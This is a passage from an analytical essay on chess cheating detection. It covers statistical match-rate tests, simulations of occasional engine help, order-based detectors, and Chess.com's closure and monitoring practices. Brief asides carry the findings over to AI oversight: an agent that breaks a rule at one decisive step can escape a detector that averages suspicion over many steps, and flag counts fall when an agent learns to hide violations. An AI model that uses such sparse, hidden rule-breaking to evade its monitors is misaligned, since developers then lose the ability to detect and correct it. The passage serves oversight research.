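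### Objections and Regan's replies

Regan answered some twenty objections that a reader sent him around 2014. Several concern moves that reveal little about skill. He excludes the first eight moves of each game and any later opening moves that strong players had made before, so memorised openings should not inflate the score. On forced moves, he cites his own games. As a young player he had a match rate of 62.4%, one of the highest in the history of the Lone Pine tournaments, but his positions were so forcing that the model expected 64.0% from a player rated 2700.

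Improving juniors are a harder problem, because their official ratings lag behind their strength. In Regan's 2013 figures, the expected match rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points. A junior rated 2000 who plays like a 2200 will match about three more moves per 100 than the rating predicts. This adds about 0.8 to the z-score over 200 moves and 1.9 over 1,000, before any correction. Collecting more games makes the problem worse, since it reduces the random error but not the error in the rating.

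Regan replies that he tests each event separately, allows some slack and uses the player's rating after the event. He estimated young players' growth during the pandemic with what he calls a "back of the envelope" formula. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) reports that the formula held up for two years with one small revision for preteens, but that he later had to limit its projections above 2000. He also regrets the lack of comprehensive studies of how young players improve. His answer is reasonable, but the verdict on a junior can then depend on an estimate with much weaker support than the move model. The same problem would be severe for an AI agent in training, because its honest ability is supposed to rise throughout.

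Regan answers least fully the objection that cheaters can use an engine sparingly. The reader pointed out that a cheater could play a few weaker moves on purpose or set the engine to a modest strength. Regan accepts that publicity about the method educates cheaters, and says the aim is to make cheating harder. He also hopes to distinguish weakened engines from people. There is a little evidence that this is possible. In 2012, Garry Kasparov correctly separated five games by human masters from five by engines limited to the same strength. Regan concedes that the issue is "of course thornier" if a cheater uses the engine on only some moves.

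The numbers support the objection, especially for strong players. By Regan's figures, a grandmaster rated 2600 who takes just enough help to choose moves like a 2800 would match the engine only three more times per 100 moves. Using engine matches alone, the test would need about 7,000 moves, or more than 200 games, to reach a z-score of 5. A player rated 1700 who copies an engine throughout is much easier to catch. The test also ignores the order of the matches, so it can miss a short burst of help in a long record.

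Even a player who cheats heavily can avoid detection because of a few genuine mistakes. In one case, both players overlooked the same tactic twice just before the deadline at move 40, and those errors turned a result that clearly supported the case for cheating into a borderline one. Regan's policy forbids excluding such moves afterwards unless there is a clear report of what happened. The policy means that some cheaters are missed, but it prevents an investigator from removing whatever weakens the case.

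An accuser who analyzed only quick moves would find superhuman play by honest grandmasters. Regan found that players in the 2024 Candidates tournaments, whose average rating was 2627, performed well above 3000 on moves they made within five seconds but at about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. This is probably because people answer easy positions quickly and get stuck on hard ones.

### Models that predict human moves

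Regan's system models all players with the same rating identically, and it measures difficulty only through engine values. It therefore treats a quiet retreat and an obvious recapture alike if their value gaps are equal. Neural networks that take the board position as input can distinguish the two moves.

The best-known statistical models of human chess moves are the Maia models, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained each network on online games by players in one rating band to predict the move a human would play instead of the best move. The models predict about half of all moves correctly. A successor, Maia-2 (2024), covers all skill levels with a single network. A cheat detector could use such a model as its baseline and look for moves that an engine ranks highly but to which Maia assigns a low probability for a player of that strength.

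Better prediction would help even without more games. In the earlier example with 200 positions, r was 0.4 in half of them and 0.7 in the rest. Suppose the true values are 0.2 and 0.9, and a better model estimates them correctly. The expected number of matches is still 110, but the variance falls from 45 to 25. The same 130 matches then give a z-score of 4.0 instead of 3.0.

This gain depends on the probabilities being right. A model that predicts the most likely move well can still assign badly wrong probabilities to rare moves, which matter most in an accusation. Anyone using Maia for this purpose would need to repeat the tests that Regan runs on Frankenstein players.

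Models of individual style use a player's past games as the baseline. McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network could identify a player from among thousands with 98% accuracy, given 100 of that player's games. If an account's moves stop resembling its owner's, somebody else may be choosing them. But a coach or a new opening repertoire can also change a player's style, and a new account has no past games for comparison.

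Another approach is to train a neural classifier on honest and dishonest games. Regan has avoided neural methods because he considers them brittle, citing work in which stickers on a street sign could confuse a car's vision system. He says he accepted a less sensitive model to get one that is robust and that he can explain. This seems the right choice for a tribunal, since an accused player can check the expected number of matches but can't check how a network's weights led to its output. A classifier also needs games with reliable labels, and if the labels come from an older detector, it will mostly learn to reproduce that detector's classifications.

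### Measures for Go

Newer Go engines allow a more intuitive measure because they estimate the final score as well as the chance of winning. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen define the effect of a move as the estimated score after it minus the estimated score before it. This is similar to centipawn loss in chess, but it is measured in the points that decide the game. It is steadier than the change in winning chances, since a one-point mistake might lower the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 near the end.

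They tried to judge a single game without knowing the player's history, a more ambitious goal than Regan's. Besides the size of the mistakes, they looked for habits that a cheater copies from the engine. Many Go engines maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin, so they play slack moves once victory is almost certain. In one suspicious game, White's moves were almost perfect until the winning chance reached 98% at move 86. After that they became less accurate, but the winning chance did not fall. Another sign is a nearly constant delay before every move, whether it is obvious or difficult.

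Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed four games this way and judged that three probably involved cheating. They acknowledge having no hard evidence, and four hand-picked games cannot give an error rate. A careful cheater can also easily hide the signs by varying the delay and sometimes choosing the engine's second suggestion.

### What recorded games can show without known cheaters

All these models are limited by game records that show the moves but not who cheated. Researchers can still estimate a false-positive rate if they have games that are almost certainly honest. Regan trains his model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019. If his estimate of 1 cheater in 5,000 to 10,000 players is right, cheating has little effect on the model.

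Online games are a riskier source of calibration data. If 2% of players cheat and match the engine 20 percentage points more often than they should, they raise the average match rate by a negligible 0.4 points, but they would dominate the highest scores. A researcher who set the threshold at the top 1 in 30,000 of such a sample would set it much too high, because it would reflect how the most blatant cheaters play. Regan avoids this by calibrating his screening test for fast chess on in-person events from 2019.

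Records can also show that something is wrong among a group of players without showing who is responsible. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Chess master crafts software to catch computer-assisted cheating*, Regan's software covered more than 31,000 tournament performances in 2015 and found a handful of indications of cheating. If everyone played honestly, that many performances should produce about 42 z-scores of at least 3, and about one of at least 4. If ten players reached 4, chance would be unlikely to explain most of those scores. Cheating might explain them, but outdated ratings or errors in the game records could also contribute.

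A test's detection rate can't be measured without known cheaters, because nobody can count the cheaters it missed. One solution is to stage the cheating. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes an experiment in which each participant judged seven games from a collection balanced between games with and without known cheating. AI developers can do the same by instructing an agent to break a rule in some runs and counting how many of those runs the detector flags. The resulting detection rate applies to the staged violations, but an agent that learns to cheat during training may cheat differently.

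## Simulations of occasional cheating: how much it gains and when it shows

Simulation also provides games in which the cheaters are known, and it can produce far more of them than any staged tournament. Two studies from 2026 simulate players who use an engine for only some of their moves. One measures how many points the help is worth, and the other measures how often a detector flags it.

### The value of one or two engine moves

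Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of Stockfish, both set to 1500 Elo, play each other. A third copy, set to the maximum of 3190, followed the game and could choose White's move a fixed number of times. The weak engines made all the other moves. Each average comes from a million games, so random error affects only the third decimal place. The weak engines choose partly at random, and 100,000 test games reached almost 100,000 different positions by White's tenth move, so the results don't depend on a few repeated games.

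| Help for White | Average score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One random move | 0.512 | none |
| Five random moves | 0.585 | about 50 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 | about 140 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 | about 255 |

The last column shows the scores converted with the Elo formula, minus White's small advantage from moving first. One well-timed move gained almost three times as much as five random ones.

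Advice is worth only the difference in expected score between the engine's move and the move the player would have made anyway. In most positions the player's own move is good enough that this difference is close to zero. Suppose 38 of a player's 40 moves are as good as the engine's and the other two each reduce the expected score by 0.2. Advice on a random move is then worth 0.01 on average, while advice on one of the two bad moves is worth 0.2. Keren's results are similar, at 0.014 for each of the five random moves and 0.19 for a single well-timed one.

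Each additional assisted move adds less. The second well-timed move gained 0.117, compared with 0.19 for the first. With a simpler timing method, White scored 0.838 with up to three assisted moves and 0.907 with up to four. When three were available, White used all of them in only 44% of games. In the rest, White often stopped short because it was already winning.

### From weak engines to human players

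An engine set to an Elo rating of 1500 does not play like a person rated 1500. Stockfish weakens itself by adding random errors to its evaluation of candidate moves, so it can make mistakes in positions that a person would find easy. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 players to guess whether their opponent was a human or a machine. The players relatively often called a weakened Stockfish's moves "strange", but they often mistook Maia, an engine trained on human games, for a person. The meaning of the 1500 setting is also uncertain. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, wrote that the developers had tied Stockfish's Elo setting to the rating of another engine, and called part of this link "a bit weak". Later versions may use a better scale.

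People are also worse at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated 1500–1520 who had reached equally favourable positions. From positions with an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines scored 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The human shortfall averaged 0.08 across all positions compared, so Keren subtracts 0.08 from 0.71 and estimates that one well-timed move would give a human player a score of about 0.63, still a gain of about 85 Elo points. But the shortfall ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, depending on the size of the advantage and the stage of the game, so subtracting the average is crude.

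Keren's helper could run the weak engine itself to determine what White was likely to play without advice. Most human accomplices can't do this and have to guess when a player is about to make a mistake.

Two experiments with people suggest that occasional help may be worth less than the simulation implies. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, and Jordan von Hippel ran one of them, the tournament that supplied the games for the seven-game survey described earlier. According to *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, eight players met in 56 online games, and the researchers sent engine suggestions at critical moments to the players assigned to cheat. Players earned money for winning, exposing cheaters and escaping exposure. PedroPinhata reported in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that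 Smerdon found the assisted players did worse on the moves they chose themselves. Smerdon thought they were distracted and felt a bit guilty, but acknowledged that cheaters may get better with practice.

In the second experiment, described in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez randomly paired 24 Spanish players rated 2100–2500 for two-game matches, with ten minutes each and five extra seconds per move. One group had no engine, another could use one throughout, and a third could ask for the best move and an evaluation three times per game. The group with unlimited engine use won every game except for one draw. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* reports that the group with three requests mostly used them in sharp positions, where one move could change the result, but felt that the help gave them no sizable advantage. They found some engine moves "confusing"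 without seeing the moves that should follow. They all expected to use the help much better after 200 or 300 games.

Neither experiment gives a score that can be compared with Keren's. One had only eight players, and the other reports impressions from interviews. They give good reason to doubt that a nervous first-time cheater would gain 140 points from one move per game, but they provide little evidence about an experienced cheater. The Spanish players also generally found the evaluations more useful than the moves. A player who learns only that the position is critical, and then finds a good move without help, may never play a move chosen by the engine.

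### What match totals leave out

Turk and Polson, whose e-value test appeared earlier, also proposed a new measure of suspicious play. They object that Regan's z-score compares a player's total engine matches with the expected total, so it doesn't account for where in the game they occurred.

In a hypothetical example, two players face the same 200 positions. An honest player has a 70% chance of choosing the engine's move in 100 of them and a 40% chance in the other 100.

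| | Matches in easier positions | Matches in harder positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Player A | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Player B | 50 | 60 | 110 |

Both players have a z-score of 0, although B did better in the harder positions than in the easier ones, which is very odd for a human. Any statistic that adds up or averages the quality of moves without regard to where they were played also does not detect this pattern. Turk and Polson prove this by shuffling the quality of a player's moves among the positions of a game, which leaves average centipawn loss, match rate and z-score unchanged.

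They then simulated such a cheater by generating honest games with averages similar to Magnus Carlsen's published ones, then rearranging the moves so that the good ones fell where an engine user might need them. This left the average loss at 4.27 centipawns, the match rate at 47% and the z-score at −1.05. Their new measure flagged this cheater in 61% of 40-game matches, while the z-score did no better than chance.

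The criticism of totals is correct, but addressing it does not require a test based on order. Regan's model already estimates how likely a match is in every position, so a tester could calculate separate z-scores for the harder and easier positions, as long as they fix the dividing line in advance. Player B would get 4.1 in the harder positions and −4.4 in the easier ones, before any correction for moves that depend on one another.

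### The Lévy area

Turk and Polson's measure, the Lévy area, comes from the mathematics of paths. Each move gets a number c for the difficulty of the position and a number q for the quality of the move. Plotting c horizontally and q vertically, and joining the points in order of play, produces a path. The Lévy area is the area between this path and the straight line from its start to its end, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of travel.

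If the difficulty rises by 2 and then the quality rises by 1, the path goes right and then up, and the Lévy area is +1. If the quality rises first, the path ends at the same point but the area is −1. If both rise together along a straight line, the area is 0. The sign therefore shows which change tends to come first.

For a whole game, the area is

A = ½ × Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁),

where t numbers the player's moves. Apart from the two ends of the game, this is the same as giving the quality of each move a weight of (cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)/2. A good move raises the area if the previous position was harder than the next one.

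Turk and Polson assume that an honest player's accuracy drops on the same move that the difficulty rises, so the area averages zero. They assume that an engine user plays an accurate move one move after the position becomes hard, which makes the area positive.

### How many assisted moves the test can detect

Turk and Polson used simulated chess games rather than real ones. Each game consists of 40 random values for difficulty and 40 for quality, which follow the assumptions above with a good deal of noise. They generated 800 honest games to learn the normal range. They then scored how unusual each new game was and ran the e-value test on these scores at α = 1%, for which the threshold is 100.

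In the simulations of occasional cheating, a player could use the engine only on the moves just after the hardest positions. Every match lasted 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Share of all moves | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | up to 12.5% | near 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 15% |
| 12 | 30% | 79% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |

A player who gets engine help on five moves per game uses the engine 200 times in a match and almost always escapes detection. A single game provides little evidence even when the cheating is heavy. When half the moves were assisted, a randomly chosen cheating game looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test accumulates evidence across games as a running product, and most of that evidence can come from a few games. In one example with strong assistance throughout, two games each multiplied the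 product by almost 18, and it passed 100 in the tenth game.

The test flagged none of 400 honest matches of up to 60 games. With that many trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.75%. In further simulations, the test flagged about one of 300 honest matches at Carlsen's level and none of 300 at the level of Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated about 145 points lower. Turk and Polson matched these simulations to the players' published averages but didn't analyse their games.

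These results confirm that the procedure has the stated error rate when honest play follows the assumed pattern, but they can't show that real players follow it. An honest player might think for a long time in a difficult position, work out a plan and then play the next few moves accurately. That would produce the same delay between difficulty and accuracy that the test treats as a sign of cheating.

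### The assumed delay

The detection rates have a similar weakness, because Turk and Polson generated the cheating data to contain the signal their test is designed to detect. They did this so that any detection would come from timing and not from a general rise in accuracy. This is a reasonable way to check the mathematics, but it provides no evidence that real cheaters leave this signal.

There is a specific reason to doubt that they do. An engine recommends a move for the position on the board, so a player who consults it in a hard position will improve that move and not the next one. The Lévy area gives no weight to the difficulty of the position in which a move is played, only to the difficulty of the positions before and after it. Here are the weights when one hard position occurs among easy ones:

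| Move | Difficulty | Weight on the quality of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hard position | 0 | −½ |
| In the hard position | 1 | 0 |
| After the hard position | 0 | +½ |

A brilliant engine move in the hard position adds nothing to the area. More generally, if accuracy rises in exact proportion to the difficulty of the current position, the formula's terms cancel and the area is zero. The area is also zero for an honest player whose accuracy falls in proportion to difficulty.

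Some real cheating could still involve a delay. A player may notice trouble only after making a poor move, or may consult the engine partway through a difficult phase that lasts several moves. But nobody has measured how common such delays are. The detection rates in the table apply to cheaters whose help arrives one move late, and the test could miss cheaters who use an engine far more heavily but get its help on time. Turk and Polson name a study of real games with known, inserted engine help as the next step.

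Turk and Polson also found that the Lévy-area test is weak against a player who takes a little help on every move. In single games it ranked such a player above an honest one only 59% of the time, while a detector based on totals did so every time. Against a cheater who changed only the timing, the Lévy-area test scored 95% and the totals detector 49%. A detector that combined the two scored 99% against the first kind of cheater and 94% against the second, and they recommend this combination.

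### Help that wins games and help that leaves a trace

Keren ran no detector on the games, and Turk and Polson's sequences of numbers have no winners, so their results can be compared only roughly. Still, there is a wide gap between the amount of help that raises a player's score and the amount that the order-based test can detect. Two assisted moves per game raised White's score from 0.515 to 0.822, and up to four raised it to 0.907. The test had almost no power until a player used more than five, and it caught 15% of cheaters only once they used twice as much help as White needed to score 0.907.

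Turk and Polson's order-based test ignores overall accuracy, which is the main evidence in Regan's method, so their results don't quantify the limits of "any move quality method" against light, selective help, as they claim. Regan told Time in 2022 that a player who cheats once or twice per game could gain an advantage without triggering his system. He added that three assisted moves in each of nine games, 27 in total, would usually be enough for him to catch a cheater. The order-based test missed 200 assisted moves.

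A rough calculation shows how well a test of match totals could detect occasional cheating. Suppose each game supplies 30 positions in which an honest player has about an even chance of matching the engine, and the cheater takes help where that chance is only 30%. Each assisted move then adds 0.7 matches on average. With Regan's 15% correction for moves that depend on one another, the expected z-scores are as follows.

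| Assisted moves per game | Keren's average score | Detection rate of the order-based test over 40 games | Expected z-score from match totals over 40 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | near 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.822 | near 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.838 | near 0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.907 | near 0 | 5.6 |

The scores for three and four moves are for games with up to that many assisted moves, using the simpler timing. On these assumptions, the match count would expose four assisted moves per game over a long match, but not one or two. Three per game over only nine games would give a z-score of about 2. Regan's rule of thumb must therefore depend on other evidence, such as his test of average error, or on a threshold well below 5. Avoiding a blunder should affect the average error more than the match count.

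A z-score of 2.8 is awkward for an investigator because about one honest performance in 400 reaches it. When critics said that his test would miss cheating on a few critical moves, Regan answered in *Littlewood's Law* that a clearly insignificant result would end the matter. Scores somewhat above 2 are the difficult ones, because they are too high to ignore but don't prove anything.

Regan also told Time that he would eventually discover any pattern of cheating, however occasional. Under the same assumptions, reaching a z-score of 5 would take about 130 games with two assisted moves each, or about 500 with one. But a player who cheated in all those games would also gain rating points, which would raise the number of engine matches expected in the test. If two assisted moves per game eventually raised a player's rating by 255 points, the expected number would, by Regan's figures, rise by about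 1.1 per game, cancelling most of the 1.4 extra matches from cheating. Testing more games would then help much less, unless the tester used a rating from before the cheating began.

Testing only the difficult positions would be more promising. Suppose a rule fixed in advance picks out eight positions per game in which an honest player has a 30% chance of a match, and these include the two where the cheater takes help. Over 40 games, the expected z-score rises from 2.8 to 5.9, because the other 22 positions no longer add noise. This requires a model that recognises the right positions and accurately predicts honest play in them. An underrated junior would also do better than expected in these positions.

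People who look at the games are not a good substitute. PedroPinhata reports that in Smerdon's tournament, 69% of the players' accusations were correct, and players were not more suspicious of opponents who had played more engine moves. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. In the larger survey, more than 4,000 people with verified ratings judged games correctly about 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

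Occasional help can therefore decide many games while leaving little evidence in the moves, especially if the player stops after a few events. An AI agent that breaks a rule at one decisive step of a long task could benefit similarly, and a detector that averages suspicion scores over every step would dilute the evidence. A developer who relied on that detector would need a larger penalty to make up for the violations it misses.

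## What chess sites report about the accounts they close

Unlike researchers who simulate or stage cheating, chess websites don't know which games involved an engine when they decide which accounts to close. Chess.com, the largest, hosted 2.6 billion games in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Board Report* (2026), and closes well over 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. Its smaller rival Lichess publishes the code of its detection tools. Nearly all the evidence about how well either system works comes from the sites themselves.

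### How Chess.com closes an account

Chess.com says in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that its software checks about 20 million games a day. The software weighs more than 100 factors together and automatically bans a player when they show that a performance is extremely improbable. The company considers the quality of the moves, the player's behaviour and data about the account, but it doesn't list the individual factors. It warns players that the accuracy score shown after a game is not a cheating test.

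In early 2025, about 85% of account closures involved no human review. *Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025) put the share at 90%. The company argues that waiting for human review of every case would let blatant cheaters keep playing.

New accounts get extra checks. In *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, Korley (2025) reports that nearly 40% of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old. The median closed account had played 52 games, down from 63 in December 2024. Korley takes the drop as a sign of faster detection, but notes that the median also depends on when people start to cheat. The site sometimes closes an account after fewer than ten games, though occasional cheating would rarely show that quickly.

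Opponents can also report a player, which almost always triggers an automatic check of that player's games. The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) attributes thousands of closures a month to these reports, but the site's own checks find the vast majority of the cheaters whose accounts it closes. Using reports only to trigger a check is sensible, since people who judged games in the survey described earlier did little better than chance.

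Players with a title such as grandmaster go through a different procedure because they can honestly play moves that would look suspicious from anyone else. A committee of eight analysts, who are titled players, statisticians or both, handles these cases. At a weekly meeting, they spend 30 to 60 minutes on each of the three or four most prominent cases, and some members are assigned to argue against closure. The site closes the account only if the committee votes unanimously for "conclusive cheating".

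Requiring a unanimous vote protects honest players but misses some cheaters. If eight analysts voted independently and each found the evidence against a guilty player conclusive 90% of the time, all eight would agree in only 43% of cases. Real analysts read the same file and discuss it, so they will agree more often than that, but their votes also protect an innocent player less than eight independent judgments would.

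### What the closure counts measure

Chess.com publishes its totals in monthly updates. The figures below come from *Another Busy Month Of Chess, Champions, And Achievements* for July 2024; the January *Fair Play Update* (2026); *From Chess.com Open To Opening Repertoires, Everything's Open* (2026) for March; *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) for May; and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) for June.

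| Month | Reports created | Accounts closed | Titled players closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 304,748 | 57,352 | – |
| January 2026 | over 1.2 million | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 833,356 | 130,217 | 18 |
| May 2026 | 1,137,272 | 163,856 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 1,043,289 | 148,623 | 18 |

A "report" here is probably an analysis that the site generates, since Korley uses the word for a study of a player's level over several games. The January figures therefore don't mean that one complaint in eight was justified. The closures also include some players who never used an engine, because sandbagging breaks the same rules. Several closures may also involve the same person, since someone who loses one account may open another.

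Closures rose by 31% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number of games rose by 14.5%. According to the January update, closures were 0.48% of active users in December 2025 and 0.52% in January. TarjeiJS, in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, gave 0.3% in July 2025. Changes to the detector, rather than more cheating, may explain some of the increase. Dan Rozovsky, the site's director of fair play, wrote in the August *Fair Play Update* (2025) that work on players who cheat soon after opening an account had raised closures slightly. The October *Fair Play Update* (2025) reported that new automatic bans caught one group of cheaters much faster than before.

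The difficulty is that three unknown quantities determine the count:

closures = cheaters × detection rate + honest players × false-positive rate.

The January figures imply about 29 million active players. If almost all of the 152,000 closed accounts belonged to cheaters, the total could mean that 0.6% of players cheated and the site caught 87% of them, or that 5% cheated and it caught about 10%. Chess.com says its research shows that fewer than 1% of players cheat, but readers can't confirm this from the number of closures without knowing what share of cheaters the site catches. An AI developer who counts flags during training has the same problem, because the count falls both when an agent stops breaking a rule and when it learns to hide the violation.

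The site may also close a significant number of honest players' accounts by mistake. If it wrongly closed the accounts of only 1 in 10,000 honest players each month, that would be about 2,900 accounts, or 2% of those it closed in January.

### Appeals and confessions

Chess.com acknowledges that it makes mistakes and calls its rate of false positives "intentional". It argues that an extremely strict threshold would almost never catch an innocent player but would let tens of thousands of cheaters continue. The company doesn't publish the rate but offers appeals figures as context. In the first quarter of 2025, it closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them.

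That is about 56 successful appeals, or one for every 5,600 closures. If each one corrected a mistake, at least 56 or so closures were wrong, and the true number could be far higher. The owners of roughly nine in ten closed accounts did not appeal. Guilty players have little reason to appeal, but an innocent person with a two-week-old account may also prefer to open a new one or leave. The team that reviews cases also decides the appeals, and players who don't know which factors counted against them can't easily show what went wrong.

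The company also cites hundreds of confessions. Danny Rensch, its chief chess officer, wrote in Quillette's *The Chess Cheating Epidemic* (2025) that he called most of the titled players whose accounts the site had closed, took their confessions and explained the sanctions. Some confessions include details that make them more convincing than a bare apology. For example, one anonymous grandmaster admitted using an engine from about move 17 of one game, and again that night against the same opponent, but in no other games.

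But Chess.com has rewarded players for confessing. Under an older policy described in *Cheating On Chess.com*, titled players who admitted cheating received a new account with titled membership, although they could not play in Titled Tuesday for at least a year. An innocent player who wanted to return had the same incentive to confess. Even true confessions provide no information about the cheaters the site missed, because they come from players it has already accused. They also can't resolve the cases of players who deny cheating.

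### Estimating cheating in Titled Tuesday

Titled Tuesday is a weekly online tournament for titled players, with cash prizes. After public criticism from some of the world's best players, Chess.com published two reports on it in 2024. The first, *Are There Too Many Upsets in Titled Tuesday?*, compared lower-rated players' results in the tournament with results in fast in-person games, and concluded that large-scale cheating was unlikely. Regan reproduced the findings and broadly agreed with them in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*.

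The second report, *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* by Chess.com's Fair Play Team (2024), tried to estimate how many players cheated. The team trained a model to predict the chances of a win, draw and loss in each game, mainly from the players' ratings. It then simulated each tournament 10,000 times, keeping the real pairings and drawing the results at random from those chances. For each player, the team found a range that covered at least 95% of their simulated scores. Players whose real scores were above their range counted as overperformers. On 18 July 2023, for example, Hikaru Nakamura scored 10 points out of 11 in the later of the day's two events, but he was not an overperformer because his range ran from 6.5 to 10.5.

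Honest players sometimes overperform by luck, so the team calculated the surplus, the number of overperformers beyond those expected by chance. In that event, 8 of the 438 players overperformed, compared with 5 in the simulations. Dividing the surplus of 3 by 438 gives an estimated cheating rate of 0.68%.

The result depends heavily on the predicted number of overperformers. If every player had a 2.5% chance of finishing above their range, chance alone would produce 11 overperformers, and the surplus would be −3. The real chance is lower because scores rise in half-point steps, so most ranges cover more than 95% of the outcomes. Nakamura's chance of exceeding his range, for example, was 1.66%. The players' scores also depend on one another, since one player's win is another's loss. Counting the overperformers in each simulated tournament accounts for both effects.

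Between November 2020 and March 2024, just under two thirds of events had an estimated rate above zero, and 99% had a rate below 2%.

These estimates measure how much cheating there is without identifying the cheaters. Even if three of the eight overperformers cheated, it would be impossible to tell from the scores which three did. It may be that none of them cheated, because 17% of the simulations of that event produced at least eight overperformers by luck. Combining hundreds of events makes the overall estimate more precise, but it doesn't make any single player's good result more suspicious.

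Account closures support this. In the year to 19 March 2024, 674 players overperformed at least once, and the site later closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in Titled Tuesday, compared with 0.7% of the other 3,666. Overperformers were five times as likely to lose their accounts, but each percentage represents only about 25 people, so about half of the players the site caught had never overperformed. The difference in closure rates may be partly because the site's staff pay special attention to players who are having an unusually good event.

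The estimated rate equals the true rate only if every cheater overperforms. More generally,

cheaters = surplus / (p − q),

where p is the chance that a cheater finishes above the range and q is the chance that an honest player does. In the July event, q was about 1.1%. If cheaters overperform half the time, a surplus of 3 implies about 6 cheaters. If they do so only a fifth of the time, it implies about 16, or 3.6% of the field. A player who uses an engine in two of eleven games could easily stay within the range.

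The team tried to find players who cheat sparingly by combining 10 or 20 consecutive events. The estimates tended to rise, which suggests that such players exist, but the vast majority of estimates stayed below 2%. Combining events does not help with players whose Chess.com ratings already reflect their cheating, because the model uses those ratings and so expects them to score well. For this reason, Regan approved of the first report's reliance on FIDE ratings. The team's main model for the second report uses both FIDE and Chess.com ratings. Simpler models gave similar estimates, but they used only Chess.com ratings, so they can't rule out this error. The outdated ratings of improving juniors cause the opposite error, because these juniors score better than the model expects.

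The team also points out that its estimates agree with the 1.1% of participants whose accounts the site closed for cheating in the event over that year. This is weak confirmation, because the estimates are shares of the players in a single event, while the 1.1% is a share of everyone who played during the year. If two players cheated in each of 100 events, the 48 or so players whose accounts the site closed could be responsible for all 200 cases by cheating about four times each. But the cases could also involve 200 different players, who would make up almost 5% of the year's participants.

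### Watching players with Proctor

In September 2025, Chess.com made its monitoring program, Proctor, mandatory for prize events. Korley (2025), in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, explains that staff can watch players through front and back cameras, listen to them, and see their screens and every running application. The site previously used Zoom calls, which were impractical for a field of hundreds. It put only some players on camera, often those who were overperforming, which could interrupt an honest player's best tournament.

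By December, the site had closed six accounts for violations that staff saw through Proctor, mostly impersonation or taking advice from someone nearby. Staff had video of the violations, so they did not need statistical analysis. Proctor gives officials direct evidence, as command logs did for Palisade's researchers. Korley also reports that closures in prize events fell by half and that suspicious overperformances off camera had "nearly vanished".

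The fall in closures alone would be weak evidence that cheating fell, since closures would also drop if cheaters found a new way to hide engine use. The drop in suspicious results is stronger evidence, because a hidden engine should still improve a player's moves. But some cheating may have moved to casual play, where Proctor is not required and the site closed more titled players' accounts. Korley attributes that increase to analysts having more time to review casual games, which is plausible, but cheaters avoiding the cameras would also cause it.

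Monitoring causes problems for honest players. Korley acknowledges complaints about slow connections. *State of Chess* reports that grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly about receiving zero-point byes (rounds without a game or any points) during the 2026 Chess.com Open. The site said that disconnecting or leaving the tournament had caused a very small number of these byes, and it changed its rules so that disconnected players are paired for the next round. Rensch said that many of the problems players blamed on Proctor came from their own connections or devices.

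### Open code and secret methods

Lichess is more open about its methods and has published two tools, Irwin and Kaladin. According to the documentation of *irwin*, the program collects a player's games, has Stockfish analyse them and passes the results to a neural network for assessment. According to Lichess's project page, Kaladin uses "insights", which are statistics about how someone plays across many games. It searches them for patterns with convolutional neural networks, a type often used to recognise images. A contributor to the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?* writes that Irwin looks for play typical of engines, while Kaladin looks for play "uncharacteristic of the players".

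The code shows what the tools examine but not how often they are wrong, which depends on the games used to train them and the score at which someone decides to act. Neither Lichess nor Chess.com publishes an audited false-positive rate.

Chess.com keeps its methods secret because cheaters would read any description of them. This concern is reasonable, and it applies to Regan's method, which is published. The company has let some outsiders examine its system. It says that Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, confirmed in 2016 that the algorithms worked as intended, and that the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after a review by statistical experts. Several grandmasters also praised it after a tour of several hours, but they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and one of them, Eric Hansen, said the agreement prevented him from giving specifics. The public cannot learn from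 any of these endorsements how often the system flags an honest player.

The case against secrecy is that accused players cannot challenge evidence they are not allowed to see. A player accused under FIDE's rules at least knows the method and the threshold. Chess.com has become more open about its verdicts. In July 2024, Korley announced in *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* that the site would publicly mark the accounts of titled players who cheated in prize events or on a second-chance account. The current policy exempts players under 18. But a public label makes a mistaken closure more damaging without giving the player a new way to contest it.

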